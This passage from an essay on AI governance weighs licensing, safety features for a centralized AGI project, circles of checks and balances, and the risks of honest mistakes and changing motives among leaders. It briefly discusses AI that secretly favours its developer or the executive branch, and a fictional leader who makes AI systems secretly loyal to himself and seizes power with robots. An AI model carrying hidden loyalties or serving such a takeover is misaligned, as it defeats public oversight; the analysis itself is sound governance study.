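Guest and colleagues suggest that governments license the development of powerful AI, control access to large computing clusters, and refuse licences to people who are likely to be malicious. They also suggest that companies protect their models from theft and think carefully before publishing them. These measures would keep some bad actors from getting powerful AI, but they would do less to stop someone who already runs a licensed company. To refuse that person a licence, the regulator would have to judge their character with the same inaccurate tests a board would use. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that limiting access to computing could concentrate power.

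Power would be most concentrated if a government merged all frontier development into one project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the United States could run such a project more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking.) She proposes seven features:

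- rules for reporting dangerous abilities, and a protected way for staff to dissent
- powers to pause training in an emergency
- a board whose decisions bind the project
- an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risks
- a geopolitics division, which would also plan for attempts to seize power from inside
- research into ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on how far AI may carry out the project's research.

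Any member of the technical staff who feared an imminent danger could halt training immediately. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Staff with less urgent concerns could take them to a panel outside their own chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having someone else represent them.

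The board would consist of civilian experts on the dangers of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse would model their appointment on that of American nuclear safety officials, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. On one of the bodies she cites, no more than three of the five members may come from the same party. Technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before training began, before anyone used it internally and before it received new permissions.

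These features fit the four conditions well when the danger is an unsafe model, but they do much less to stop a leader from misusing a safe one. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board as far as possible to technical safety and leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposal. A model could pass every check and still do what a power-hungry president asked. Davidson and colleagues would add supervision by the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries, and would let several organisations sell access to the project's models. They accept that a single project could ease the race between companies, but would avoid one unless it was necessary to reduce other risks.

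### Who controls the controllers

Somebody also has to appoint the board and judge whether it is doing its job. If the president does this, somebody has to check the president, and so on. This is a practical problem. According to Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest*, the US executive branch has every reason to look for AI that secretly favours its developer, but no such reason to look for AI that secretly favours the executive branch. No independent body audits models for that, and AI companies depend on the executive branch for much of their commercial success.

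The best argument that structure can end the regress is that checks can form a circle, so nobody sits unchecked at the top. The board checks the chief executive, a regulator checks the board, courts and the legislature check the regulator, and voters, whom none of them appoints, can remove the legislators. Madison's constitution works roughly like this. Nobody in the circle has to be especially virtuous, provided they have different interests and cannot easily collude. If three bodies each have an independent 50% chance of ignoring a piece of misconduct, the chance that all three ignore it is only 12.5%.

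Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will support such an arrangement out of self-interest. Nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, so even an ambitious leader has a reason to want protection from rivals. This reason will weaken as one company or country pulls ahead.

Self-interest can also make a circle collapse. Davidson and colleagues note that coups often succeed by looking inevitable. Suppose 100 officers care only about being on the winning side, and a coup fails if at least half of them resist. They will all resist if each expects the rest to, but if each expects the rest to give in, the coup will succeed even though power is spread among 100 people. The same could happen to directors, regulators and judges who believed that an AI company had become too powerful to oppose.

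Somebody therefore has to be willing to resist before it is clearly safe. A few officers with a reputation for refusing illegal orders make resistance look more likely to succeed, which gives selfish officers a reason to join. People also have to interpret rules honestly, particularly when a leader claims that an emergency justifies an exception. With advanced AI, only a few people may be able to understand the evidence, and secrecy may reduce that number further.

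These arguments are compatible, because needing some trustworthy people is different from needing to know who they are. The group of 20 is fairly safe if each member has a 10% chance of refusing, even though nobody could identify the refusers in advance. The House of Commons that Hume admired relied on its honest members in the same way. Spreading power widely makes it more likely that some honest people will be in a position to object, without anyone having to verify them. When only two or three people control a decision, the group is too small to offer this protection, so their individual characters matter a great deal.

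### If everyone meant well

If a perfect test showed that a chief executive sincerely wanted to protect the public, the company could expect the executive to answer honestly and would need fewer checks on small decisions. It would still need controls, because sincere people make mistakes.

If an executive wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe 10% of the time, an independent reviewer does so 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 2% of the time. Requiring both to approve each launch would therefore prevent four-fifths of the executive's errors, but it would also cause some unnecessary delays.

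Competition increases the danger from honest mistakes. Suppose five companies could each launch an equally dangerous model, and each has well-meaning leaders who misjudge such a model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one company will launch. A bad plan was less likely to succeed when it needed many people's help, but one person's mistake is enough to cause a launch. Guest and colleagues recommend limiting how many developers can take such risks on their own, or requiring a licence for each risky launch.

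A well-meaning leader may also launch a model despite knowing the risk, because a more reckless rival would otherwise launch first. Verifying one leader's intentions doesn't remove this pressure, and verifying every leader's intentions would help only if each knew the results for the others. A rule that binds every company would let them all wait.

Good intentions can even motivate someone to seize power. Davidson and colleagues include among the possible motives a belief that not taking control would lead to a catastrophe. The LessWrong post describes a fictional project leader, Nathan Reeves, who fears that the military will turn his technology into a weapon. He makes the project's AI systems secretly loyal to himself, and when the president tries to escalate a conflict, he surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. Reeves might well have scored highly on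 a test of whether he wanted to prevent a war.

Motives can change, too. If a leader whose intentions have been verified has a 2% chance each year of coming to care more about power than about the public, the chance of this happening within 15 years is 26%. The leader may also die or retire, and the successor will inherit any powers the company gave to the leader it trusted. George Washington declined to seek a third term as president, and for more than a century his successors mostly followed his example voluntarily. The United States added a two-term limit to its constitution only in 1951, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections.
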